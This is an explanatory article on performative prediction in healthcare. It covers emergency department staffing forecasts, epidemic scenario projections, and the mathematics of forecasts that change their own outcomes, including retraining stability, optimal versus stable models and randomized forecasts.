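# Health forecasts that change what they forecast: hospitals, epidemics and AI advisors

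## How a health forecast comes to change its own outcome

Hospitals and public health agencies forecast how many patients will arrive, how crowded a department will be, which patients will deteriorate and how fast an epidemic will grow. They make these forecasts so they can act on them, and their actions often change what they forecast. Machine learning researchers call a prediction that influences the outcome it predicts a performative prediction. Philosophers and economists earlier called much the same thing a reflexive prediction. The effect makes forecasts hard to grade and alters the data that analysts use to fit the next model.

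A hospital might forecast, a day ahead, how many people will be waiting in its emergency department. On a Sunday in January, it forecasts 40 for Monday evening, compared with the usual 25. The nursing managers call in extra nurses and open an overflow room. Monday is busy, but patients move through faster than they otherwise would have, and 28 people are waiting that evening. The forecast was therefore 12 too high. It may simply have been a bad forecast, or 40 people might have been waiting if nobody had acted, in which case the error of 12 is the benefit of the forecast.

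The numbers are invented, but hospitals do work this way. *An Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Predicting Emergency Department Overcrowding* describes forecasts of how many patients will be waiting 6 and 24 hours ahead. The 6-hour forecast is meant to prompt surge staffing, bed reassignments and the use of overflow rooms, and the 24-hour forecast is meant to inform staff schedules, intensive care bed planning and decisions about diverting patients. Hu, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing a prediction driven framework for emergency department nurse staffing*, documented a daily routine at a large American academic hospital in the summer of 2022. Each morning staff entered recent arrival counts, software forecast the next day's arrivals, and before noon nurse leaders received an email with the forecast and a recommended staffing level. If the recommendation exceeded the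 plan, they recruited extra nurses at incentive pay.

### From forecast to record and back

The loop begins with data on past patient counts, the calendar and the weather. A model fitted to those data produces a forecast, someone uses the forecast to make a decision, the decision changes what happens, and the hospital records the result. Analysts later retrain the model by refitting it to newer data, which include outcomes that the earlier model helped bring about.

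A forecast can fail to change the outcome at several points. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) separates three things that people often confuse: whether clinicians use a model, what they decide after seeing its output, and whether anyone carries out the decision. A nurse leader may accept a recommendation for four more nurses but find nobody free to come in. It is also easy to credit the model wrongly when a patient's treatment matches its recommendation, since the clinician may have chosen that treatment without looking at the model.

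Retraining makes the effect last. Suppose that on a January Monday in the invented hospital, 40 people wait if there are no extra nurses and 28 if there are, and that managers call in the nurses whenever the forecast exceeds 35. The first model, fitted to years in which nobody acted on forecasts, predicts 40, so managers call the nurses and the hospital records 28 people waiting. If analysts refit the model on this winter's Mondays alone, it predicts 28, managers don't call the nurses, and 40 people wait. Refitting it on that Monday raises the forecast to 40 again. If analysts instead use an equal mix of Mondays with and without extra nurses, the model predicts 34, just under the threshold, so managers again don't call the nurses.

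It would help if the data included the number of extra nurses on each shift. Xie, Zhang and Cheung (2026), in *When Prediction Shapes the Future*, point out that organisations often keep forecasts, decisions and records in separate software systems, so nobody links each forecast to the action taken and its result. Outcomes alone don't show whether a process was naturally calm or staff kept suppressing its volatility, or whether staff averted an emergency or the forecast was a false alarm. If managers call in extra nurses on every Monday of this kind, even a complete log will contain no such Monday without them for comparison.

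### Capacity, policy and individual choice

A forecast can change its own outcome through three channels. The first is capacity, as in the invented hospital, where managers change how many staff and beds are ready. NHS England's *AI tool improving outcomes for patients by forecasting A&E admissions* describes a longer-range tool that forecasts hospital admissions from accident and emergency (A&E) departments three weeks ahead and by age group. Hospitals use it to plan beds for groups such as children, and to move resources to elective care when they expect demand to be low.

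A forecast can also change its outcome through policy. A health agency that expects a bad influenza season may widen vaccination, and a government that expects full intensive care units may restrict gatherings. Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, describe how this can become a cycle. A forecast of a high peak motivates quarantine or distancing, which lowers the expected peak. The milder outlook then motivates easing these measures, which lets the peak rise again. They contrast this with weather forecasting, where people's responses to a forecast have no measurable effect on the weather.

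The third channel is individual choice, which needs no official decision. Someone who sees a predicted five-hour wait drives to another hospital, and someone who hears that infections will double next week stays at home. Individual choice also affects how well a policy works. *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a rule that lets a household meet one outside person at a time. One resident sees a different friend every night while another sees the same friend all winter. Both comply, but the virus spreads very differently. How seriously each takes the threat depends in part on the projections they have seen. Van Basshuysen and colleagues regarded this route as more speculative than the influence of models on advisers and ministers, which leaves a written record.

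During an epidemic, people respond to the disease itself as well as to forecasts of it. *SL-BiLEM* (2026), which presents an epidemic model that includes human behaviour, describes a loop in which reported cases raise people's sense of risk, people cut their contacts, and later cases fall, all without any forecast. So when an epidemic declines after an alarming forecast, the forecast may have caused all, some or none of the decline.

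### What the response can move

Whether a forecast changes its own outcome depends on which quantity it forecasts. Extra nurses change how crowded an emergency department is, but they hardly affect how many people fall ill and come in. *Crowding in the emergency department in the absence of boarding* follows an established scheme that sorts the causes of crowding into input (arrivals), throughput (staffing, internal processes and test results) and output (departures, and the delays when admitted patients wait for a ward bed).

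A unit's census is the number of patients present at a given moment. Over a long enough period, the average census equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average length of stay, a rule that queueing theorists call Little's law. With 10 arrivals an hour and a four-hour stay, the average census is 40. If extra nurses shorten the stay to three hours, it falls to 30, while arrivals remain at 10 an hour. The extra nurses would therefore make a forecast of 40 patients look wrong without changing how accurate a forecast of 10 arrivals an hour looked. Hu and colleagues used a weighted census, in which a patient who is only waiting for a ward bed counts as a third of a patient, because such patients need less nursing.

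This makes some working systems much easier to check than others. Hu and colleagues forecast arrivals, so the nurses who came in did little to distort the comparison between forecast and outcome. In December 2025 the UK government reported, in *Faster treatments and support for health workers as AI tackles A&E bottlenecks*, that 50 National Health Service organisations were using a tool that forecasts attendance and is "constantly trained on seasonal health data". Constant retraining is less of a worry for attendance than it would be for waiting times. *Predicting the Unpredictable*, however, moves from forecasting arrivals to forecasting waiting-room surges in live operation, with a model that is meant to guide staffing and to be retrained over time. Such forecasts are useful to a hospital, but they can
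 change staffing, which can change the surges, and the model can then be retrained on the altered outcomes.

Changing a hospital's capacity in response to a forecast does not affect arrivals, but other responses can. If the hospital diverts ambulances because of the forecast, or publishes it and patients go elsewhere, fewer patients arrive.

### Forecasts that defeat or fulfil themselves

A forecast is self-defeating if the response it causes makes it wrong, and self-fulfilling if that response makes it right. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give a clinical example of each. In the first, a model predicts that a patient leaving hospital will soon be readmitted, so a nurse arranges follow-up care and the patient stays well. In the second, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, so the clinicians withdraw life-saving treatment and provide supportive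 care, and the patient dies.

Self-defeating forecasts can cause harm, although the familiar examples involve a disaster that someone prevents. If a hospital department forecasts a quiet night, managers may send staff home. The patients who do come then wait longer, and the department fills up.

Both definitions are about causes, which the size or direction of a forecast's error can't establish. A forecast that came out too high is self-defeating only if the response to it brought the number down. Knowing that requires the counterfactual, what would have happened if people had carried on as usual, which nobody observes. Ortmann (2025), in *Performative paternalism*, points out that the defence "it would have been right if people had not reacted" can therefore be made for any bad model as well as any useful one. Forecasters can't ignore the problem either, because a model that repeatedly seems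 to overestimate loses the public's trust, whatever the reason.

### Forecast, projection and conditional forecast

Part of the confusion comes from judging scenario projections as if they were forecasts. In *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) define a forecast as an unconditional statement about what will happen, so a forecaster who does not know whether the government will close schools has to include that uncertainty in the forecast. A scenario projection states what would happen under given assumptions, without claiming that they will hold. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) describes in *Scenario Modeling Methods* how it modelled COVID-19 for the winter of 2025–26, once assuming that no variant able to evade much of the population's immunity would emerge, and once assuming that a moderately evasive one would arrive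 in November. If no such variant arrives, the second projection cannot be judged wrong, because its assumption was not met.

Suppose an agency projects 1,000 hospital admissions a day if nobody changes behaviour. The government restricts gatherings, people stay at home, and admissions peak at 300. The projection of 1,000 assumed no restrictions, so the fair comparison is between the 300 and what the same model projected with restrictions in place. Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues (2025) tell health departments in *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* that when events differ from a projection that assumes no change, the assumption may have failed and the model may be sound. The model may also be unsound, so someone has to check both whether the assumptions held and whether the model did well where they did.

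Even specialists use the word "forecast" inconsistently enough to cause problems. *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report, notes that people often apply it to projections, scenarios, worst cases and estimates of the present situation alike. Scenarios can also be combined into a forecast. Runge and colleagues show that this works if the set of scenarios covers the important uncertainties and modellers weight each scenario by its probability.

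A conditional forecast gives a separate prediction for each action a decision-maker might take. It resembles a scenario projection, but its conditions are the decision-maker's options. The decision-maker will choose one of them, so the prediction for that option can be checked against what happens. Whether a condition is an option depends on the reader. The CDC chooses its national vaccination recommendation, but a hospital has to guess what it will be. *Mathematical modelling for pandemic preparedness in Canada* describes a partial example, in which Canada's public health agency issued a forecast of the current course together with what might happen if measures were tightened or relaxed.

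*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows the appeal of conditional forecasts with a simplified example. A forecaster announces the probability of many COVID-19 cases, and policymakers impose distancing if it is above one half. Distancing always prevents many cases, and without it they always occur. Announcing 80 per cent therefore makes the true probability zero, while announcing 30 per cent makes it 100 per cent, and no single probability is correct. But the conditional forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct, and it stays correct after policymakers read it and choose distancing.

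Conditioning a forecast on policy works when the forecast affects cases only through that policy. If people read the forecast and choose to stay at home, cases change even without a distancing policy. An agency also can't get a good conditional forecast just by asking an accurate forecasting model what would happen under a new measure. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) argues that the answer depends on assumptions about how the measure would change transmission and behaviour, and that these assumptions are often unstated or missing from the model.

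### What happens to measures of accuracy

Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher scores to patients who go on to have an event than to patients who do not. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 40 in 100 patients with a predicted readmission risk of 40 per cent should return. If follow-up care halves that risk, only 20 return and the model looks badly calibrated. If patients scored at 20 per cent receive no extra care and return at that rate, discrimination also falls, because the two groups now have the same readmission rate. Acting on the mortality score, by contrast, makes it look more accurate, because each death that follows a withdrawal of treatment counts as a correct prediction. A hospital that judged the two scores on accuracy alone would keep the mortality score and drop the readmission score. *Evaluating Prediction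 Model Impact Using Observational Data* stresses that good calibration and discrimination do not establish that using a model helps patients.

A prediction interval is a range with a stated probability of containing the outcome; over many forecasts, 95 per cent intervals should contain it about 95 times in 100. Brouwer and colleagues give an example for Michigan, projecting 4,100 reported cases a day six weeks after a first infection, with a 50 per cent interval of 2,400 to 7,800 and a 95 per cent interval of 1,500 to 15,100. These intervals account for uncertainty about quantities such as the doubling time but not for any change in behaviour, so an outcome of 800 cases a day would not by itself be evidence against the model.

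### What each kind of evidence can reach

A mathematical proof can show what follows from an assumption about how outcomes respond to forecasts, such as whether repeated retraining converges, but not whether any real hospital satisfies that assumption. A simulation can also estimate quantities such as an epidemic's peak. The modeller specifies how quickly people cut their contacts when the outlook is bad, and the estimate is only as reliable as that rule. Experiments can measure how people respond by showing a forecast to a randomly chosen group and not to others, though often over short periods and with hypothetical choices.

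Studies of working hospitals capture real patients and real staffing decisions, but leave more doubt about causes. Hu and colleagues compared a single department before and after the new routine, and they acknowledged that, without a comparable department alongside it, other changes over the same months could have affected the comparison. Patient risk scores provide many more cases, but in every record the score is hard to separate from the treatment it triggered. Xie and colleagues list methods that could separate the two: explicit assumptions about how the process evolves, deliberate variation in the policy, experiments and simulators.

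Archives of epidemic forecasts, stored before the event and scored with the same formula, show how large the errors were and when they grew. They do not show whether an error came from a poor model or from people's response to the forecast. Case histories can sometimes connect a forecast to the response, because minutes and dated decisions record who saw a projection and what they did next. But nobody can rerun an epidemic without the projection, so a direct comparison exists only where someone arranged it beforehand, for example by not using the forecast on some days or at some sites.

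## What the mathematics proves about forecasts that move their target

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone, because a forecast published with enough authority and reach would change what people did and so make the forecast wrong. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), opens with this argument. Morgenstern thought it applied to predictions about the social world in general. If he was right, an influential forecast of an epidemic can't be correct either.

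Two replies came in 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, and Herbert Simon wrote about election polls. They agreed that publishing a forecast can change the outcome, but showed that, under certain conditions, at least one forecast still comes true after it is published.

### A forecast that allows for its own effect

Suppose that before each winter a health agency forecasts the average number of people that hospitals in its region will admit with influenza each day. Call the forecast θ (theta). If the agency forecasts zero, nobody takes precautions and hospitals admit 120 people a day. Higher forecasts persuade more people to get vaccinated and avoid crowds, and each additional admission in the forecast prevents half an actual admission. Average daily admissions are therefore 120 − 0.5θ. The numbers are invented, and for now every winter is identical apart from the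 forecast.

If the agency publishes a forecast of 120 admissions, hospitals admit 60. The forecast would have been right if the agency had kept it private, which is why Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions from public ones. If the agency publishes 60, hospitals admit 90. But if it publishes 80, precautions prevent 40 admissions and hospitals admit 80. Mathematicians call 80 a fixed point of the rule, meaning that when the rule is given 80, it returns 80.

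The 1954 argument proves that a fixed point exists even when nobody can write down the rule relating outcomes to forecasts. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 120, the diagonal marks where the two are equal. The rule's curve starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. If the curve is unbroken, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct. The argument requires the outcome to stay within bounds and to vary continuously with the forecast, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to several quantities at once.

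Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, later summed up the result as showing that, for most self-defeating predictions, at least one correct prediction exists in principle. However, Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

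Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that even where a correct forecast exists, the forecaster must know the whole response to find it, including how far people will believe the forecast. If only half of the public believes the influenza agency, each additional admission in the forecast prevents only a quarter of an admission, and the correct forecast is 96. If the agency assumed that everyone believed its forecast, it would publish 80, and there would be 100 admissions.

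Palacio-Vera's own model relaxes this requirement by letting people revise their expectations after each error. It contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. A patient who avoids an emergency department because everyone else seems to be going there acts as a hermit, and a household that stocks up on medicine because others are doing so acts as a tracker. If hermits make up a significant share of the group, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a public forecast can be correct even where a private one could not be, because people bring about whatever it predicts.

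### Retraining towards a stable model

An agency that doesn't know the response can still publish a forecast, record what happens and refit its model. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out when this procedure converges. Their framework covers models that make a separate prediction for each patient or each day, so θ now stands for all of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers). The influenza model has only one parameter, the forecast itself.

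The distribution map, written D(θ), gives the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when model θ is in use. For the influenza agency, D(80) is the spread of daily admissions in a winter for which it has published 80. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) gives the penalty that model θ incurs on a case z. The penalty here is the squared error, so a forecast that misses by 10 admissions costs 100. The performative risk is the average penalty on the data that the model's own use produces:

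PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution D, and the analyst only has to find the model parameters θ that fit it best. In the performative risk, θ appears twice, because changing the model changes both the predictions and the data used to evaluate them.

Retraining ignores this second effect. Each round, the analyst finds the model with the lowest average loss on the data produced under the current model. Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimization. With squared error, the best single forecast is the mean, so each winter's forecast is the previous winter's average. Starting from 120, the agency forecasts 60, then 90, 75, 82.5 and 78.75, and eventually settles at 80. The model that forecasts 80 is performatively stable, meaning refitting it on the data it produced returns the same model.

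The distance from 80 is 40 in the first winter, then 20, 10, 5 and 2.5. It halves every time because the response has a slope of one half. If people respond three times as strongly, so that admissions are 120 − 1.5θ, the fixed point is 48, and retraining moves the forecast away from it. An agency that starts at 50, almost correct, then forecasts 45, 52.5, 41.25, 58.1 and 32.8. Since admissions can't fall below zero, its forecasts eventually alternate between 120 and 0. By the 1954 argument, a correct forecast exists throughout, but retraining doesn't reach it.

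Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem generalizes this contrast. Retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε (epsilon), the sensitivity of the distribution map, limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average shift in outcomes that would turn one distribution into the other. If raising the forecast by 10 lowers every day's admissions by 5, the distance is 5 and ε is 0.5.

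β (beta) and γ (gamma) describe the loss function. The slope of the loss tells the analyst which way to adjust the model, and β is the most that this slope can change when the data or the model change by one unit. γ is the least curvature the loss can have, so it measures how firmly the data pin down the best model. For squared error the slope is 2(θ − y), where y is the outcome. It changes by 2 when either θ or y changes by 1, so β and γ are both 2 and γ/β is 1. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence in the influenza example when ε is 0.5 but not when it is 1.5.

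The proof bounds how far apart two models can be after one round of retraining. If two models differ by some distance, the data they produce differ by at most ε times that distance. The models refitted to those data differ by at most β/γ times as much as the data do, so a larger curvature γ keeps them closer. After one round, the two models are therefore at most εβ/γ times as far apart as before. If that factor is below 1, repeated refitting converges to the same model from any starting point.

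Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing, so the choice of error measure matters. Squared error is the most favourable case, because γ can never exceed β. Absolute error has no curvature, so the theorem doesn't cover a model fitted to minimize it, however weak the response. Such a model may still settle down, as it would in the influenza example if the daily variation is symmetrical.

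Real data also add noise to each refit. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining on large enough samples ends up close to the stable model, but their proof requires ε to be below half of γ/β. The number of cases it requires grows exponentially with the number of variables recorded for each case. The influenza example just misses this guarantee because its ε is exactly half of γ/β, although its forecasts would still hover around 80.

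An agency can also adjust its model part of the way in each round. Perdomo and colleagues analyze a version in which the analyst takes one small step towards a better fit before using the model again. Their guarantee for small steps also requires a weak response, but in the influenza example partial adjustment works even when the response is much stronger. With the slope of 1.5, an agency that moves halfway from its old forecast to the latest average goes from 120 to 60, 45 and 48.75, and converges on 48. Moving halfway helps because the forecast is self-defeating, so full refitting overshoots. With a strongly self-fulfilling forecast, each refit moves further in the same direction, and smaller steps only slow it down.

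### Stable models and optimal models

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. It need not be the stable one. Suppose that a higher influenza forecast also makes daily admissions steadier, because people who have been warned avoid the large gatherings that cause sudden surges. Let the variance of daily admissions be 900 − 5θ. The average squared error is the variance plus the square of the gap between the forecast and the mean, so

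PR(θ) = 900 − 5θ + (120 − 1.5θ)²

The gap is zero at the stable forecast of 80, and the risk is 500. The risk is lowest at θ = 81.1, where the mean is 79.4 and the risk is 497.2. There the agency overstates mean admissions by about 1.7 a day, which adds 2.8 to the squared gap but cuts the variance by 5.6. Retraining still leads to 80 because the refitted forecast depends only on the mean.

The same thing happens in Perdomo and colleagues' own example, a biased coin whose outcome moves towards the prediction. With illustrative numbers in their formula, the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time when the prediction is 50 per cent, and each further 10 points of prediction add one point to the chance. The stable prediction is 72.2 per cent, which is exactly how often heads comes up. The optimal prediction is 75 per cent, although heads comes up only 72.5 per cent of the time. The exaggerated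 prediction has a lower average error because it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

A model can have the lowest error on the data that results from its use and still be systematically wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to lower this error, which is called performative risk. Learning fits the model to the world as it is, while steering pushes the world to where the model has less error. Neither depends on whether patients are better off.

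Stability is easy to check by collecting data while the model is in use, refitting the model, and seeing whether it changes. Optimality is much harder to check. Data from winters with a forecast of 80 cannot show that 81.1 would have done better, because the agency can observe the variance under 81.1 only by publishing 81.1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber for this reason.

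If the response to a forecast is weak, the difference between stable and optimal models may not matter much. Perdomo and colleagues prove that these models differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change when an outcome changes by one unit. This limit can be very loose. If influenza forecasts can miss by up to 100 admissions, L is 200 and the limit is at least 100 admissions, while the actual gap is 1.1.

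### When no single forecast is correct

Governments often respond to a forecast only when it crosses a threshold. Suppose the influenza forecast affects admissions only through a restriction on gatherings, which the government imposes whenever the forecast exceeds 100 admissions a day. Hospitals admit 120 people a day without the restriction and 70 with it. If the agency forecasts 100 or fewer, there is no restriction and hospitals admit 120, so the forecast is too low. If it forecasts more than 100, hospitals admit 70, so the forecast is too high. Every possible forecast is therefore wrong, and retraining makes the forecast alternate between 120 and 70 forever.

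This doesn't contradict the 1954 result, because the response is no longer continuous. It jumps at a forecast of 100, where the curve would otherwise cross the diagonal. The response also has no finite sensitivity ε. Raising the forecast from 100 to 100.1 changes admissions by 50, which is 500 times the change in the forecast, and a smaller step over the threshold gives a larger ratio. Perdomo and colleagues include a similar example in which no stable model exists.

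A performatively optimal forecast still exists here, but it is undesirable. A forecast of 100 leads to 120 admissions, an error of 20, while a forecast just above 100 leads to 70 admissions, an error of about 30. The agency therefore minimizes its error by publishing 100, the highest forecast that does not trigger the restriction, and 50 more people a day are admitted than if it had published 101.

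Physicians often treat patients whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that this makes the likelihood of the outcome jump at the cutoff. The convergence theorem then doesn't apply, even if the treatment has only a modest effect. One solution is to forecast admissions separately with and without the restriction, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* does for distancing. Another is to choose between forecasts at random.

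### Valid forecasts that explain nothing

The influenza agency could publish 100 in 60 per cent of winters, chosen at random, and a number slightly above 100 in the rest. Admissions would average 0.6 × 120 + 0.4 × 70 = 100, which matches the average forecast. An analyst who pooled the records of all winters and refitted a single forecast would get 100 again.

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that if the outcome is bounded, it is always possible to make forecasts that pass a collection of tests, however the outcome responds to the forecast. Each test gives more weight to some kinds of cases or some levels of forecast, and the forecasts pass if the weighted errors average roughly zero. Forecasts can therefore be right on average for old and young patients separately, or for high and low predictions. But the tests have to vary continuously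 with the forecast, so they can't single out the winters with a forecast of exactly 100, even if admissions in those winters were always 120.

The forecaster doesn't need to know in advance how people will respond to a forecast. In one method that Perdomo uses, the forecaster keeps a running sum of past errors, weighting each by how closely that case and forecast resemble the present ones, and looks for a forecast that makes the sum zero. After many rounds, the forecaster draws at random from the forecasting rules used so far. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about four times as many cases. This rate is no worse than in ordinary prediction, where forecasts don't influence outcomes.

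This is a stronger answer to Morgenstern than the 1954 result, because it does not assume continuity and comes with a procedure. But Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can be useless. In the influenza example, the randomized forecast misses by 20 in 60 per cent of winters and by 30 in the others, an average squared error of 600. The variance of admissions across those winters is also 600, so the forecasts explain none of the variation. Always publishing 100 would miss by 20 every winter, a squared error of only 400.

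Perdomo's own example is more extreme. The chance of an event is one percentage point above the prediction if the prediction is 50 per cent or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single prediction is correct. A forecaster who picks randomly between 50 per cent and a number slightly above it passes every continuous test, but has a squared error of about 0.25, the same as for predicting a fair coin toss. Predicting zero instead makes the event happen 1 per cent of the time, with a squared error of 0.01. So a forecaster who passes all the tests can have 25 times the error of one who deliberately moves the outcome towards certainty.

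Likewise, a clinical risk score that affects treatment can be well calibrated even when a different score would have led to more predictable outcomes.

### How many models stability takes

Putting a new model into use is slow and expensive. The influenza agency can do it once a winter, and a hospital may have to retrain staff and change its software each time. Farina and Perdomo therefore count deployments as well as cases and computing time. A deployment is a model that someone has to put into use and observe.

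Farina and Perdomo look for a stable mixture of models. The forecaster draws a model at random from the mixture each time, and the mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower error on the pooled data. The influenza agency's mix of 100 and slightly more than 100 is an example. Farina and Perdomo prove that an analyst can find a stable mixture in roughly d × log(1/tolerance) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and the tolerance is how far from exactly stable the mixture may be. They assume only that the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped), and nothing about how outcomes respond. Each extra decimal place of accuracy adds a roughly fixed number of deployments, whereas it multiplied the number needed by the best earlier method, which grew as a power of 1/tolerance.

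The method repeatedly halves the range of possible models. The strong influenza response, 120 − 1.5θ, for which retraining failed, is an example with a single parameter. Suppose the agency knows only that the stable forecast is between 0 and 120. It publishes 60 and sees 30 admissions, so 60 was too high. It then publishes 30 and sees 75, so 30 was too low. Forecasts of 45, 52.5 and 48.75 lead to 52.5, 41.25 and 46.9 admissions, and after five winters the agency knows that the stable forecast is between 45 and 48.75.

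More parameters make this much slower. For a model with 20 parameters and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives about 90 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors, or more than seven years at one a month. Farina and Perdomo also prove that, in the worst case and at high accuracy, no method can do much better. Many real responses are surely simpler than the worst case, but the proof rules out a method that is fast for every possible response.

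The randomness is not always necessary. If εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model. This holds even when the ratio equals 1, where ordinary retraining can cycle forever. If the ratio is above 1, a single stable model still exists as long as the response is continuous, but Farina and Perdomo cite a proof that finding one can be computationally intractable. People might also be reluctant to accept a randomly chosen forecast. A hospital could perhaps rotate between staffing models without anyone objecting, but fewer people might believe an epidemic forecast if the agency admitted to randomizing it.

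### What retraining picks out

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves more about strong responses by assuming more about their form. It treats the average outcome as the sum of a stable signal, which does not depend on the model, and a feedback term proportional to the prediction. In the influenza example, the stable signal is 120 and the feedback coefficient is −0.5. For an individual patient, the stable signal might be how ill they are on arrival.

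Hardt proves that if the analyst adds a large enough penalty on the size of the predictions, retraining finds the stable signal, up to a change of scale, even when the feedback is much stronger than the signal. Statisticians call this penalty regularization and normally use it to stop a model from fitting noise, but here it damps the feedback. With a penalty weight of 1, the agency publishes half of last winter's average each time, and its forecasts now converge to 34.3 under the strong response of 120 − 1.5θ.

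The forecast of 34.3 admissions a day shouldn't be used without correction, because hospitals admit exactly twice as many people, 68.6 a day, in a winter with that forecast. To correct the scale, the analyst needs the feedback coefficient, which Hardt's formula uses to turn 34.3 into the stable forecast of 48.

The agency can work out the coefficient from three successive forecasts. In the original example, without a penalty, the forecasts are 120, 60 and 90. They change by −60 and then by +30, so the coefficient is 30/(−60) = −0.5. The stable signal is 60 + 0.5 × 120 = 120, and the stable forecast is 120/1.5 = 80, so the agency can skip the remaining rounds. The same calculation on 50, 45 and 52.5 gives 48, even though those forecasts were moving away from it. But the calculation relies on ratios of changes, so it becomes unreliable near the stable point, where the changes are small and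 ordinary variation between winters can exceed them.

Who responds to a forecast also affects which signal retraining favours. Suppose that two districts would each have 120 admissions a day without a forecast, and that the feedback coefficient is −0.5 in one and −0.2 in the other. Their stable forecasts are 80 and 100. Both are correct, but an official who used them to judge which district had the greater underlying need would be misled, because the districts differ only in how people respond to warnings.

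### Where hospitals and epidemics break the assumptions

The retraining examples so far all assume that the same forecast always has the same effect. Perdomo and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, requiring that a model produce the same distribution of data whenever it is used. This rarely holds in epidemics, because a severe winter leaves more people immune, a new variant can undo that immunity, and people who have heard several alarming forecasts may stop paying attention. Hardt shows that the effect of a bad starting point can still fade with retraining when the signal and the feedback change over time, provided the feedback stays weak enough or the penalty is large enough. If the signal and feedback repeat in a regular cycle, as seasons roughly do, the forecasts settle into a cycle too, but if they change arbitrarily, there may be no single stable model.

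A delayed response can make a forecast look stable when it isn't. Suppose that people respond to the influenza forecast one winter late. The agency publishes 120 and hospitals admit 120, because nobody has reacted yet. The agency refits, gets 120 again and concludes that its model is accurate and stable. The next winter hospitals admit 60, which shows that the forecast was not stable. The forecasts run 120, 120, 60, 60, 90, 90 and still reach 80, but they take twice as many winters as they would without the delay.

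The results can be even more misleading when the response to a forecast is spread over two winters. Suppose half the response comes in the same winter and half in the next, so that admissions are 120 minus a quarter of this winter's forecast and a quarter of last winter's. Starting with no earlier forecast, the agency publishes 120, then 90, then 67.5. Hardt's three-forecast calculation now gives a feedback coefficient of +0.75, which would mean that the forecast is self-fulfilling, and a stable forecast of zero admissions. In fact, the forecast is self-defeating and the stable forecast is still 80. Hardt warns that successive changes no longer isolate the feedback when effects vary over time.

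Most of these theorems also deal with a single forecaster. Suppose that two agencies publish influenza forecasts for the same region, and that each additional admission in either forecast prevents three quarters of an admission. If one agency held its forecast fixed, retraining would bring the other's to a stable value, because 0.75 is below 1. If both start at 50 and retrain every winter, the combined slope is 1.5, and both forecasts diverge through the same values as the single agency's did: 45, 52.5 and 41.25. Neither agency could discover this by studying only the effect of its own forecast.

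Perdomo's 2025 guarantee has a related limit inside a single hospital. It lets each patient's outcome depend on that patient's characteristics and prediction, but not on other patients' predictions. This assumption fails when a patient gets the last intensive care bed because of a high risk score, which changes what happens to the next patient who needs it. It also fails when someone gets vaccinated because of a forecast, which protects that person's contacts too.

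## Simulated epidemics and experiments on how people respond to forecasts

The theorems on retraining take people's response to a forecast as given. Anyone who simulates an epidemic has to specify that response, but many modellers start from the SIR model, which doesn't include one. It divides a population into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the removed (R), who have recovered with immunity or died. New infections occur at the rate αSI, where α is the contact rate, which stays the same however many people fall ill. People leave the infected group at the rate βI. With S as a share of the population, the number of infected people grows while αS exceeds β and declines once too few susceptible people remain. If nearly everyone starts out susceptible, 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak when α is three times β, and 15 per cent when α is twice β.

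Record and Pershing let the contact rate change, moving it towards a target that falls as the outlook worsens. The outlook is the share of people infected now in one set of simulations and the forecast peak in the other. A simulated forecaster recalculates that peak at every moment from the ordinary SIR formula. The forecaster assumes that the current contact rate will last, so each forecast ignores the response it will cause.

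When the simulated population responded quickly to current infections, the peak was about 8 per cent lower than with no response. When it responded to the forecast, the peak was about 12 per cent lower. A forecast gives people an earlier warning and more time to react, since it can already show a high peak when only one person in a thousand is infected. When the population took about 10 of the model's time units to change its habits, responding to current infections had almost no effect on the peak, but responding to the forecast still achieved most of the possible reduction.

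Record and Pershing then deliberately distorted the forecasts by multiplying them by factors from 0.4 to 1.6. Overestimates gave people more time and, if they responded fast enough, lowered the peak further than accurate forecasts did. Underestimates raised the peak and left less time. If people responded very slowly, errors in either direction had little effect.

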